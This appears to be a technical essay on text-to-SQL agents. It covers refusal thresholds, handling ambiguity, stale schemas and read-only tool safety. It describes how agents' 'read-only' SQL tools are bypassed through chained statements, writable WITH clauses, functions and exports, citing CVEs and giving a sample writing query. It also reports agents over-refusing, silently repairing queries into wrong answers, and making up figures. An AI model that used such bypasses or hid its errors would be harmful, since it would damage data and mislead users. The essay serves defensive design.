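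Grading by accuracy alone sets both C and R to zero, so the threshold is also zero and every guess is worth making. *TrustSQL* (Lee et al., 2024) proposed penalty-based scoring for text-to-SQL, which takes points off for wrong answers. In a simple version, a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, so a system gains by answering only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 9 that is 0.9, slightly above the 0.85 in the example because refusing carries no penalty here. EHRSQL, a 2024 competition on health records, also penalised wrong SQL and, according to Saxer and colleagues, rewarded systems that wrote no SQL for unanswerable questions.

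Current models often fall short of these thresholds even on sound questions. Lin and colleagues ran the models' SQL for 1,726 of the original questions, and about 72% of the queries written under the plain prompt returned the right result. At that rate, an agent that cannot tell its good queries from its bad ones should refuse every question if a wrong answer does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

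In the assumed mix of 1,000 questions, the plain prompt would give about 247 wrong answers to sound questions and miss 68 flaws. Detecting flawed questions therefore addresses the smaller source of error. But benchmark questions may be harder than a support clerk's, so a firm needs to measure the error rate on its own questions.

The firm also needs to check whether the agent's probabilities are accurate. If the agent assigns a group of answers a 0.9 probability of being correct but only 80% of them are, it will give answers that a threshold of 0.85 should have stopped. The firm can check by having someone verify a sample of past answers and comparing the results with the agent's probabilities.

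The rule should not be applied to a missing tenant, because code can read the tenant exactly from the session. A threshold of 0.985 would still accept up to 15 wrong guesses in every 1,000 answers, and each could disclose another company's data.

### Detecting questions that have no answer

The simplest way to detect unanswerable questions is to add an instruction to the prompt. Saxer and colleagues tested this on a cancer-research database, using an open model, Llama 3.3, and 80 unanswerable questions in eight categories. When the prompt gave rules about when not to answer, the model detected only 37% of the questions. When the researchers added worked examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, detection rose to nearly 80%. The added examples did not reduce accuracy on a separate set of 99 answerable questions.

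Results varied widely between categories of question, as in PremiseSQL. With both kinds of example, the model caught almost every question about a column that did not exist, but only half of those about missing values, such as genes in "Martian cancer tissues", because a schema lists columns and not their contents. It caught three in ten of the questions that could refer to more than one column. Each category has only ten questions, so these rates are rough. The worked examples came from the same set of 80 questions, which probably helped the model, and a firm would have to collect its own.

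The same experiment shows that repairing failed queries can make an agent less safe. When a query failed, the program sent the database's error message back to the model and asked for a correction, up to three times. This eliminated the database errors but increased the number of wrong results, which, unlike errors, gave the user no warning.

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to answer or refuse before the model writes anything. As the model reads a question and a schema, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers, called hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. A small separate network, trained on labelled examples, uses the activations from a middle layer to estimate the probability that the question has one valid answer in the database. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model writes SQL. The method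 builds on the reject option, which lets a classifier decline a case. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between rejections and errors in 1970.

The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of cases caught, averaged 88.5% on one open model and 88.8% on another. The detector added about 2 milliseconds, whereas methods that compare several sampled answers have to run the model many times. These averages somewhat overstate its performance, because one of the four test sets covers reading comprehension and another is a private set on which several methods scored above 97%. It scored about 80% on ambiguous database questions.

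A firm can use this method only if it runs the model itself, since the method requires access to the activations. It also has to retrain the detector for each new domain, which took about 300 examples and ten minutes on one graphics processor. The detector estimates whether a question has an answer, which is different from the p in the threshold rule because the model can still write the wrong SQL for an answerable question.

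### Asking the user

For "affected customers", refusing would waste a question that the user could clear up in a few words. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, built a system that looks for a reason to ask:

1. One model call states the most likely reading of the question.
2. Another receives that reading and has to find a different one that the wording also supports.
3. The system turns each reading into SQL and runs both queries.
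4. If the results differ, the system shows the user both readings with their results and asks which one the user meant. If they are the same, it drops the duplicate.

In the orders example, the two queries would return 90 and 35, so the system would ask the user to clarify. In a month when no customer reordered, both queries would return the same number and the system would answer without asking. That is fine for a single answer, but if the firm saved the query for a monthly report, the two readings could give different numbers in later months without anyone noticing.

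On a benchmark of 440 questions, 131 of them ambiguous, Yin and colleagues' system scored an F1 of 0.679 when the models were given only the schema. The strongest earlier system, trained on that benchmark, scored 0.618. When the models were given the full database, the earlier system led by 0.786 to 0.729. Yin and colleagues' system took about 40 seconds per question, which is slow for a support clerk. It also runs queries before determining which one the user wants, so it depends on a read-only role and tenant limits in the database.

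Yin and colleagues point out that the two errors are not equally harmful. When the system misses an ambiguity, it silently returns an answer that may be wrong, whereas a false alarm leads to one extra question. They therefore advise firms for which a missed ambiguity is the more harmful error to accept less certain alternative readings, so that the system asks more often.

Without help, models ask for clarification too rarely. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models in conversations with simulated users. When the models relied on their own diagnosis of the question, they asked for clarification in 40.9% of ambiguous cases. With no diagnosis step, they asked in about two thirds, so a wrong diagnosis was worse than none. When the researchers told them what kind of ambiguity was present, they asked in 99.5%. More than nine in ten of the models' questions addressed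 the real ambiguity.

Even when the type of ambiguity was known and the models nearly always asked for clarification, they produced correct SQL for only 32.3% of ambiguous questions on one set of databases and 39.8% on the other. The true figures may be higher, because experts who checked a small sample of the benchmark's reference SQL judged only 75% of it correct. The test did not include proprietary models.

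*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not ask all the clarifying questions it had planned. The agent was given 171 tasks with three or four ambiguities each, and a prompt told it to plan its questions first. It planned 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. After a few replies it became confident and wrote the query, without deciding that the remaining questions were unnecessary.

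PlanPool keeps the agent's list of questions outside the model. The agent can add a question, ask it or explicitly drop it, but cannot submit a query until the list is empty. The model still judges what is unclear, but code can check whether it has dealt with everything it identified. An agent left to itself ended 17.0% of tasks with a wrong answer and an unresolved ambiguity, compared with 10.5% with a prompted plan and 8.2% with PlanPool. The average number of questions was 2.3, 3.3 and 4.2 respectively.

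PlanPool also made the agent rely less on lucky guesses, which the accuracy figures don't show. Without PlanPool, the agent left an ambiguity unresolved but still answered correctly in 40.4% of tasks, because its unstated assumption happened to match what the user wanted. With PlanPool, this fell to 32.2%. On a second set of tasks, PlanPool did not improve accuracy, but it reduced lucky guesses from 35.6% to 19.1% of tasks.

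Forcing the agent to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, above PlanPool's 81.3%, but only about half of those questions concerned a known ambiguity. The simulated users always cooperated, while a real user might have stopped replying. The researchers had also kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the clarifications.

The threshold rule can also be used to decide when to ask the user a question. With the earlier values and a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, an answer with a 0.5 probability of being right has an expected value of −4, compared with −0.5 for refusing. If the user's reply raises the probability to 0.95, the expected value of answering rises to 0.5, a gain of 1 over refusing, minus any penalty for the interruption. If the reply raises the probability only to 0.8, the agent should still refuse, and the question has wasted the user's time. The ABISS models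 would be in that position, since they were right at most four times in ten after asking.

Some questions that seem ambiguous are matters of permission. One ABISS category covers questions such as "List the students in my department", where the system does not know the user's department. Sullutrone and colleagues class these as ambiguous because the user can supply the missing fact. Asking the user works if they may see every department and only want to narrow the list. If the department limits what the user may see, the system has to take the department from the session, as with a tenant.

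### The argument for refusing by default

Sometimes a check cannot finish, or the agent has no sound estimate of p. The system then needs a default, and the argument for making that default a refusal runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a disclosure. If the agent shows tenant 17 a figure that includes other tenants' orders, the firm cannot make the user forget it. The agent can still answer a refused question later.
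2. A refusal is visible and a wrong figure is not, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's point about denying access by default.
3. An agent builds further steps on a silent error. If the user says "send each affected customer a voucher" and the agent uses the narrow reading, 35 customers get one and 55 do not. By the time somebody notices, the agent may also have reported the cost and closed the case.
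4. A mistaken answer therefore usually costs much more than a mistaken refusal. If the agent cannot show that an answer is probably right, it should refuse.

The argument is strongest when the tenant is missing, because all three premises hold. The premise about disclosure doesn't apply to "affected customers", since both readings use only tenant 17's data. The premise about further steps is weaker when a person reads the figure and knows roughly what to expect. For questions of meaning, the argument therefore supports a threshold, which should be set according to how the answer will be used.

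Some refusals are invisible, such as a blocked query that returns a count of 0. If the agent refuses valid questions every day, people also stop reporting refusals, so an engineer may not hear about the one that indicates a fault.

### What refusing costs

The most direct objection to refusing is lost availability. Suppose orders are failing, and a manager at tenant 17 needs a rough count to decide whether to close the shop. The penalty for refusing, R, may then be 5 instead of 0.5. If the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 9, the threshold for answering falls from 0.85 to 0.4, and the agent should give its best estimate and label it as an estimate. A firm that sets R once, on a quiet day, will therefore refuse too much in a crisis. The objection is weaker against tenant checks, because the manager's urgency does not reduce the harm to the other 199 companies if their data is exposed.

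Over-refusal is a more everyday problem. An agent that turned away 429 of 900 sound questions would be of little use, however few flaws it missed. But a model can detect many flaws and still answer nearly all sound questions. Lin and colleagues found that, under the warning prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 70.6% of flaws and wrote SQL for 99.5% of sound questions, while DeepSeek V3.2 detected 89.8% of flaws but wrote SQL for only 45.5% of sound questions. In the assumed mix of 900 sound and 100 flawed questions, Gemini would miss about 29 flaws and refuse 4 or 5 sound questions, while DeepSeek would miss about 10 and refuse about 490. A firm can therefore avoid most needless refusals by choosing its model carefully, provided it tests candidates on sound questions as well as flawed ones.

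Refusals may also push people towards less guarded tools. After three refusals, a clerk may ask a colleague with wider access to export the orders table to a spreadsheet, where row-level policies don't apply and the firm no longer knows who reads the data. None of the benchmarks above can measure this risk, because their simulated users have no other way to get the data. The risk is a reason to offer an alternative with each refusal, such as a clarifying question, a narrower query that the agent can run, or the name of someone who can help.

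Some emergencies justify going ahead before a check has finished. If the service that confirms the schema description is down during an outage, an operations manager may prefer an unconfirmed count to none. The firm can provide an override for such cases, but the model must not be able to invoke it, or the agent could use it to get round a refusal. A named person should authorise the override for one query or a short period, the answer should carry a warning, and the system should log who used the override and why. Someone should review the log, because frequent overrides suggest that the check is too strict or that people have stopped taking it seriously.

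This kind of override should apply to doubts about accuracy but not to the tenant filter. An operations manager who needs figures for every tenant can use the separate reporting role, which works the same way in an emergency.

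## Checking that the agent's picture of the database is current

An agent can understand a question and still answer it wrongly if its description of the database is outdated, because the model has little other information about the database. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 500 questions about a standard test database. It answered 2.4% correctly without a description of the tables and 62% with a hand-written one.

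Developers supply the description in four main ways:

| Source | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Someone changes the schema and nobody edits the prompt |
| Retrieved descriptions, which a search selects for each question | Nobody updates the search index after a change |
| A cached copy of the catalogue, the database's own list of tables and columns | The schema changes after the program made the copy |
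| Live inspection, which reads the catalogue for every question | The schema changes between the reading and the query |

Mishra and colleagues describe their system as live, but it reads the catalogue only when the server starts, so it misses later schema changes until someone restarts it. The system in *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) keeps one copy per chat, and Ijaz acknowledges that this copy becomes stale if the schema changes during the session. If one user opens a chat before a schema change and another opens one after it, they could get different answers to the same question.

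### How a change shows itself

If the firm renames a column, the next query that uses the old name fails with an error. Nobody gets a wrong figure unless the agent repairs the query incorrectly.

When the stored values change, a query that uses the old ones still runs without an error. Suppose that on 12 September the firm replaces the status "failed" with "payment_failed" and "delivery_failed", to record why each order failed, but leaves the existing rows alone. By then 48 of tenant 17's orders have failed that month, and another 82 fail before the end of it. The model's description of the database still lists "failed" as the status to look for, so the agent reports 48 failed orders for September instead of 130. If the firm had converted the old rows too, the agent would report 0, which a user might question, but 48 looks like a normal monthly count.

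The closest measurement, in *SilentProbe* (2026), covers web services rather than databases. Agents often filtered on a value that the service did not use and got an empty result with no error. In 11 of 94 such cases, the agent tried another value, but it never found the right one. In 41% of cases it wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and in 12% it made up a figure. The agent in the orders example has even less reason to try again, because its result isn't empty.

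A model can avoid this mistake by listing a column's values before filtering on them. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes this practice in successful runs of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that completed 28 of 30 attempts at one database task. Here, `SELECT DISTINCT status FROM orders` would have shown all three failure statuses, though it would have meant running an extra query on a large table.

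A new table without row-level security, like the refunds table in the earlier example, can expose other tenants' data. Giving the model an up-to-date description of the database increases this risk, because live inspection includes the new table immediately, while a description from last month would omit it.

### Tests with changed schemas

In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how models cope with ten kinds of schema change. They added, removed, renamed, split or merged either columns or tables in databases from BIRD, kept the questions the same, and adjusted the reference SQL where necessary. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result for some of these changes. Code Llama is a small open model that the researchers trained on BIRD, once with the original schemas only and once with altered schemas as well.

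| Change | GPT-4 | Code Llama, original schemas | Code Llama, altered schemas too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 58 | 57 |
| Renamed columns | 45 | 54 | 52 |
| Added tables | 48 | 40 | 58 |
| Split tables | 47 | 38 | 46 |
| Merged tables | 45 | 43 | 45 |

GPT-4 was hardly affected, but Code Llama lost 18 points when the database description included irrelevant tables. It had seen only relevant tables in training and had learned to join all of them. Training on altered schemas fixed this problem but recovered only part of the loss caused by splitting tables. These models are several generations old, so the pattern is more informative than the scores.

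The researchers also trained Code Llama to decline when the schema lacked a column or table a question needed. It gave the correct refusal in about 84% of such cases and mostly wrote SQL in the rest. It also wrongly refused nearly 8% of ordinary questions. Newer models have a similar weakness, as the PremiseSQL results showed.

Zhang and colleagues showed the model the new schema in all of their tests, so their results measure how well a model adapts to a change it can see. A stale schema description is a harder problem, because the model cannot adapt to a change that doesn't appear in its input. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *The World Won't Stay Still* that most benchmarks for tool-using agents keep schemas and tools fixed. There is little data on how often stale descriptions cause wrong answers in production.

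Even a current description doesn't guarantee that answers stay the same after the schema changes. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, stored the same social-media data in ten differently organised databases and put the same 15 questions to four recent models. A model's answers from two of the databases agreed, on average, 34% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. On retail data, with clearer questions and some newer models, agreement ranged from 47% to 89%.

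One of the social-media databases kept live streams in the same table as other live content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the filter that separates them, and its query returned about 2,000 extra rows. A firm that reorganises its tables may get a similar error on the first question afterwards, even if it refreshes the description immediately.

### How repair can hide an error

Suppose the firm renames `status` to `order_state`. The orders table also has a column called `payment_status`, which can contain "failed" too. The agent's next query uses the old name, and the database replies:

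```text
ERROR: column "status" does not exist
```

Many agents pass such an error to the model to get a corrected query. The model picks the nearest name in its description of the database, `payment_status`, and the query runs. It returns 210, because it counts every order with a failed card payment, including those that customers then paid for with another card. The user reads "210 orders failed" and never learns that there was an error. If the description is stale, it doesn't contain the new name, so the nearest name in it will be wrong.

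Automatic rewriting can cause the same mistake even when the catalogue is current. Mishra and colleagues' system checks column names before it runs a query. If a name is unknown but the table has a column whose name ends with an underscore followed by that name, the code substitutes that column without confirmation. In the orders table, this rule would turn `status` into `payment_status`.

With no description, 488 of the 500 queries in the study failed with an error and none returned a wrong result. With the full system, which supplies a description, checks names and repairs queries, 313 answers were right and only 13 queries failed with an error, but 174 ran and returned a wrong result. The full system is more useful, but its users can no longer rely on seeing an error when something is wrong. The study doesn't separate the effect of repair from that of the description. In a further test,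 the program compared each result with the right answer, flagged the wrong ones to the model and had it try again, but this corrected none of the 174.

Ijaz's repair loop sends the model the database's error messages, including PostgreSQL's suggestions of similar column names. It accepts any query that runs and returns at least one row. On 437 BIRD questions, the loop raised accuracy for three of five models and lowered it for two. For each model, it turned 17 to 24 right answers into wrong ones. Ijaz attributes these losses to correct queries that returned no rows, which the loop treated as failures. Repair increased the average time per question from 5–11 seconds to 9–36 seconds.

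A repair rate that counts only whether queries run can look perfect even when some answers are wrong. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) tested an agent on Chicago's crime records in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*. All 160 queries that failed their first check passed on a later attempt, but the researchers did not record how many of them gave the right answer.

Many of these failures were probably harmless. The database had upper-case column names such as `INCIDENT_DATE`, and PostgreSQL converts a name to lower case unless the query puts it in double quotation marks. The resulting error, `column "incident_date" does not exist`, has the same form as the error a query gets after a column is renamed. But adding the quotation marks does not change what the query means, whereas substituting `payment_status` does.

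A retry is safe if it preserves the query's meaning. After a dropped connection, the agent can resend an identical read query if the server sets the tenant again. It can also correct quotation marks or add a missing comma. Code can compare the tables, columns, filters and constants in the original query and the retry. If any differ, the agent has written a new query and should start again from the user's question with a fresh description of the database. In some of its successful runs, Llama 4 Maverick inspected the schema after an error and then rebuilt the query.

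Changing constants until rows appear is unsafe for the same reason. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) analysed 75 faulty repairs made by its own tool. In some, a model had replaced a constant with a "recommended" value. Three of the 75 came from fixed rules, which include a corrector for column spelling.

### Comparing fingerprints before a query runs

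A schema fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a table's structure. If the structure changes, so does the code. This query computes one for each table in PostgreSQL:

```sql
SELECT table_name,
       md5(string_agg(column_name || ':' || data_type, ','
                      ORDER BY ordinal_position)) AS fingerprint
FROM information_schema.columns
WHERE table_schema = 'public'
GROUP BY table_name;
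```

This short version covers only the names, order and types of columns. A production version should also cover keys, constraints, view definitions and row-level policies. The server uses the fingerprints in this order:

1. When it builds the description for the model, it stores each table's fingerprint alongside.
2. When the model has written a query, a parser lists the tables in it, and the server computes their current fingerprints.
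3. If a fingerprint differs, or the server cannot compute it, the server refuses to run the query.
4. The server rebuilds the whole description, because the data may have moved to a table that the query didn't mention.
5. The model writes a new query from the original question, and the server checks that one too. After a second mismatch, the agent stops and tells the user why.

Checking only the tables in the query lets the agent keep working while developers change unrelated ones. In the earlier example, moving order status to a new column would have changed the fingerprint of the orders table, and the server would have refused the query that returned 61. The check should add little delay. Mishra and colleagues' server read the columns of 18 tables in under half a second, while Ijaz's system took at least five seconds on average to answer a BIRD question.

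The schema can still change between the comparison and the query. To prevent this in PostgreSQL, the server can open a transaction, take a read lock on the tables, compare the fingerprints and then run the query. The lock makes any structural change wait, so the query needs a time limit, or a slow one could delay a release.

Ijaz suggests having the database send a notification when its schema changes so that the program can discard its cached description. This saves work, but it fails open if a notification is lost, because the program keeps using the old description. The comparison before each query is therefore still necessary.

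### Approved views and live inspection

A developer can reduce the agent's dependence on the schema by giving it approved views instead of tables:

```sql
CREATE VIEW failed_orders WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
SELECT id, tenant_id, customer_id, created_at
FROM orders
WHERE status IN ('failed', 'payment_failed', 'delivery_failed');
```

The agent counts the rows in the `failed_orders` view, so it doesn't need the status values. When the firm changes those values, a developer updates the view in the same release, and the agent's description remains correct. The view also continues to work if someone renames a column in the orders table. If someone tries to drop a column that the view uses, PostgreSQL rejects the command unless it also drops the view, so the developer finds out about the problem before the users do.

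The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends a semantic layer that defines business terms such as "active users" and the permitted links between tables in one place, rather than leaving them to the model.

Someone has to write and maintain the views, and the agent can't answer a question that no view covers. Live inspection covers every table the role may read, but it adds a step to each question and shows the model more of the catalogue. By default, any PostgreSQL role can read the names of all tables and columns in its database, even where it can't read the rows, and a table name such as `acquisition_targets` can itself reveal sensitive information.

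The Oracle catalogue view used in Mishra and colleagues' system lists only tables that the connected account owns. An agent's role should own no tables, so its list would be empty. The developer would need a different view that lists the tables the role has permission to read.

Views are the better choice for an agent that serves customers of 200 companies, because the agent cannot query a new table until someone approves a view of it. Live inspection suits the firm's own analysts, who ask less predictable questions and are more likely to notice an odd result.

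### What a fingerprint misses

A fingerprint would not have prevented the answer of 48. The status column had the same name and type before and after 12 September, so the fingerprints would have matched and the query would still have run. If the database restricts the column to a list of permitted values, a fuller fingerprint can include that list. For an ordinary text column, the server can store the distinct values with the description and regularly compare them with the values in the column. It would then find "payment_failed", which the description lacks, and could refuse questions that filter on status until someone updates the description.

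Such comparisons don't catch a change in what an existing value means. The firm might start recording orders that customers cancelled as "failed", or switch an amount column from dollars to cents. Only the people who make the change know about it, so the release process has to require them to update the description or the view. A view can also go out of date, and `failed_orders` would also return 48 if nobody had added the two new statuses to it.

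Checking only the tables in the query can also miss relevant changes in other tables. If the firm starts to record order status in a new table but keeps the old column, the orders table's fingerprint stays the same while its status column goes out of date. A fingerprint doesn't detect out-of-date rows either, such as those on a copy of the database that lags behind the original.

The description of the query tool can also change. Hansen argues in *MCP tool schemas are contracts, not comments* that a model may use a tool too often if its description becomes broader, or stop using it if a parameter changes, with no error in either case. The post includes no measurements, but guarding against this takes little work. The server can fingerprint the tool's name, description and parameters in the same way, and a developer can review any difference before the agent sees the new version.

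## Keeping writes out of a read tool

A query tool can have an accurate, unchanged description and still alter the database. In the orders example, the user adds "and clear them" to a question, and the agent sends an update through the tool it uses for counting. The update runs if the tool's database role has write permission, perhaps because the firm reused its main application's account.

### One tool name for two kinds of action

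A general SQL tool usually has a name such as `execute_sql`. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) describes such a tool as the fastest way to connect a database to a model. But the tool has the same name whether it runs a count or an update, so neither software nor people can tell from the name which is about to happen.

Permission rules often depend on the tool's name. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) connects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a graph database, and notes that a rule denying an MCP tool cannot depend on the call's parameters. A developer can allow, block or require approval for `execute_sql` as a whole, but cannot allow only its reads. The paper's system therefore has one tool for reading, which the agent may use freely, and another for writing, which the agent must ask to use each time.

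The approval screen may not help either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares several approval screens, and the one it treats as conventional leaves out the call's arguments. On that screen, a reviewer would see a request to use `execute_sql` and nothing about orders. A log that records only the tool's name and whether the call succeeded also omits the arguments. An engineer investigating why the next count gives 0 would find only successful calls to `execute_sql`, with no sign that one of them changed 130 rows.

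### What a tool declares about itself

MCP lets a server attach four hints to each tool. In March, the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gave these defaults for a tool that declares nothing:

| Hint | Default | What the client should assume |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool can change things |
| `destructiveHint` | true | A change may destroy something, not just add to it |
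| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating a call may have a further effect |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool may deal with outside systems |

These defaults fail closed because they assume the worst case for any tool without hints. But many servers declare no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. As of March, no client showed the hints on its approval screens. A client must also treat hints from an untrusted server as unreliable, since the server can declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete files.

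A read-only hint applies to the whole tool, not to each call. If a developer accurately declares that `execute_sql` can write, a cautious client asks for approval before every query, even one that only counts rows. To avoid this, the developer may declare the tool read-only and add a check meant to block writes. A client that relies on the hint then skips approval, and unless the database role is also limited, only that check protects the data.

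### How a query that starts as a read can write

Text that looks like a read can do something else in at least four ways.

Many database drivers accept several statements in one string, separated by semicolons, and run them in turn, so an update can follow a harmless count query.

In PostgreSQL, a `WITH` clause, which names an intermediate result for later use in the query, can contain a change. A model might write this in reply to the user at tenant 17:

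```sql
WITH cleared AS (
  UPDATE orders
  SET status = 'cleared'
  WHERE tenant_id = 17
    AND status = 'failed'
    AND created_at >= '2026-09-01'
    AND created_at <  '2026-10-01'
  RETURNING id
)
SELECT count(*) FROM cleared;
```

The query returns 130, which is the right answer, and leaves no failed orders from September to count again.

A `SELECT` can also call functions that do more than return a value. One of the firm's developers may have written a function that cancels an order. Built-in functions can read files on the database's machine or connect to other systems, as AI2SQL's vendor post *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* shows for several database products.

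Finally, an export command sends rows to a file or, in PostgreSQL, to a program it starts on the same machine. The export doesn't change any tables, but the program can do anything the database's operating-system account can do.

Most published cases involve an attacker who plants SQL in text that the model reads, but in the orders example there was no attacker, and the user openly asked for the change.

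### What each defence does with an unfamiliar statement

Developers use five main defences, and the important difference is what each does with a write that its author didn't foresee.

| Defence | What happens to the write | Where the defence has gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First-word check | It runs if the text begins with an allowed word | Everything after the first word |
| List of forbidden words | It runs unless it contains a listed word | Commands and functions that nobody listed |
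| Parser with a list of permitted forms | The parser rejects it | Parts of the query that the code doesn't compare with the list |
| Read-only transaction | The database rejects it | Text that can end the transaction, and effects outside the tables |
| Role with no write permission | The database rejects it | Functions that run with their owner's permissions, and session settings |

Checks on a query's first word and lists of forbidden words fail open. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an MCP server that checked whether the query text began with `SELECT`, but its driver would also run any statements that followed.

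ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, used both checks in a tool called `run_sql_readonly`. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool searched the text for forbidden words, checked the first word and then sent the whole text over a connection that allowed several statements. In his test, he followed an ordinary read with a command that renames a table. The database renamed the table, but the tool reported only the successful read. The list of forbidden words also lacked the commands that change settings, lock tables and end other users' sessions.

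The sources list different versions of ProxySQL as having the flaw. Sawicki lists 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, all of which he tested, and gives 4.0.9 as the fixed version. The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) lists 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 and gives 3.0.9 as fixed, but the record's version data also include releases numbered 3.1 and 4.0. Operators on any of these lines should therefore check that their release contains the fix. Sawicki recommends connections that accept only one statement, a parser that approves each statement separately, and database credentials that cannot write.

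Amazon's MCP server for PostgreSQL also relied on a list of forbidden words in its default read-only mode. The list was incomplete, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), bulletin 2026-101. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, a vendor post, compares the code before and after the fix. The list included the command that changes a session setting, but the code searched for the command's name as a whole word, so it missed the function that does the same thing.

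HOL warns that a query could use the function to turn off row security, but in PostgreSQL doing so only makes a filtered query fail, as described earlier. The greater danger for the orders database is that the same function can change `app.tenant_id`. Version 1.1.7 of the server added the function to the list.

AWS's bulletin 2026-104, *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), describes an export command that passed the same server's read-only check. An attacker could use it to run operating-system commands on the database's machine if the firm managed its own PostgreSQL server and the agent's role was a superuser or had permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed this too. It came out on 25 June, more than two months before either bulletin.

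Amazon's MySQL server had a similar flaw that let comments inside a statement hide it from the check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) describes read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the MySQL user's permissions as the effective boundary.

Developers still build new systems around such lists. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL system that blocks nine kinds of statement, including insert, update and delete. The nine include none of the commands that ProxySQL's list missed. Lists of forbidden words can also block harmless queries. If the code searches for parts of words, a column called `updated_at` may trigger a refusal.

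A parser with a list of permitted forms breaks a query into its parts and rejects any part that isn't on the list, so a forgotten entry leads to a refusal. But the code has to check every part against the list. Postgres MCP Pro, another server, didn't check the names of functions in the `FROM` clause, which normally names the tables. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), this let a query read files on the database's machine. Such a query changed no data, but the flaw has a severity of 9.2 out of 10. When Forkast reported on it, the project had a fix under review but hadn't released it.

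In a read-only transaction, the database determines which statements to allow, and it can parse every statement it can run. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL wrapped each query in a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (21 August 2025) showed that a query could bypass this protection because the driver accepted several statements in one string. The query could end the transaction and then write with the database role's full permissions.

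Datadog's fix sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one SQL statement. It also closes the connection after each call so that the next user doesn't inherit changed settings.

Few users got this fix. An independent researcher had reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code in May and archived the project the same day, but didn't publish a corrected package. In August, the flawed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

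Ijaz sets the database connection to read-only and calls this a hard boundary. The setting makes each new transaction read-only, so, as with Anthropic's server, it works only if the model's text cannot end the transaction. A read-only transaction also protects only the tables. PostgreSQL still lets a query change session settings or export rows.

It isn't clear how common such flaws are. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways round read-only mode in 14 MCP servers, including MariaDB's official one, but doesn't say how many he tested. The causes were incomplete lists of forbidden words, weak validation and code that pasted tool arguments directly into SQL. Vivek's account needs some caution, because he founded Draxlr, which sells a hosted alternative, and his article dates Datadog's post eight months too late.

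### A role that cannot write

Both bulletins on Amazon's PostgreSQL server call a dedicated role with minimal permissions the strongest control. For the orders database, the role could look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO agent;
ALTER ROLE agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
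```

If the model sends the `WITH` query above, PostgreSQL rejects the whole statement, regardless of how its text begins, because the role lacks permission to update the orders table. The role fails closed because it cannot change a table until somebody grants it permission.

None of the published cases involves a write getting past such a role, but this is limited evidence because security advisories cover product flaws and seldom the accounts users set up. A better reason to rely on the role is that the database checks permissions each time a statement runs, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the statement.

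The role may still be able to write through functions. A developer can write a PostgreSQL function that runs with its owner's permissions, and by default every role may execute a new function. If the firm has such a function for cancelling orders, the agent could call it in a `SELECT`. The last line of the code makes transactions read-only by default, which also blocks writes inside functions, but a session can turn that default off. The firm should withdraw the general permission to execute functions and let the agent execute only the functions it needs.

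The role also does not prevent a query from changing settings on a shared connection. Datadog Security Labs showed that one user's query could set a one-millisecond time limit, causing other users' queries on that connection to fail until the server replaced the connection.

Some databases don't offer read-only users. *Thinking in Graphs* uses one of these, the free edition of Neo4j, so only its tools separate reading from writing. A read-only copy of the database would be a stronger barrier, though its data may lag behind the original.

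### The wrong connection and the wrong database

A read-only role doesn't protect the database if the tool connects under another account. Core-MCP's *January 2026* (2026), a changelog for a set of MCP tools, describes a query tool that silently used the application's default connection, which could write, if the configured one was invalid. Users wouldn't have noticed because their questions were still answered. The tool now stops with an error if the configured connection doesn't exist.

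The same release tightened the pattern that a permitted query has to match. According to the changelog, the new pattern blocks function calls, but the pattern printed there still allows letters followed by parentheses, which is the form of a function call. The read-only database user, which the changelog lists as another layer of defence, is therefore still needed.

A server can detect a wrong connection when it starts:

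```sql
SELECT current_user,
       has_table_privilege('orders', 'UPDATE');
```

The server should not start if the account isn't `agent` or the second value is true. A full check would also cover other tables and other kinds of write.

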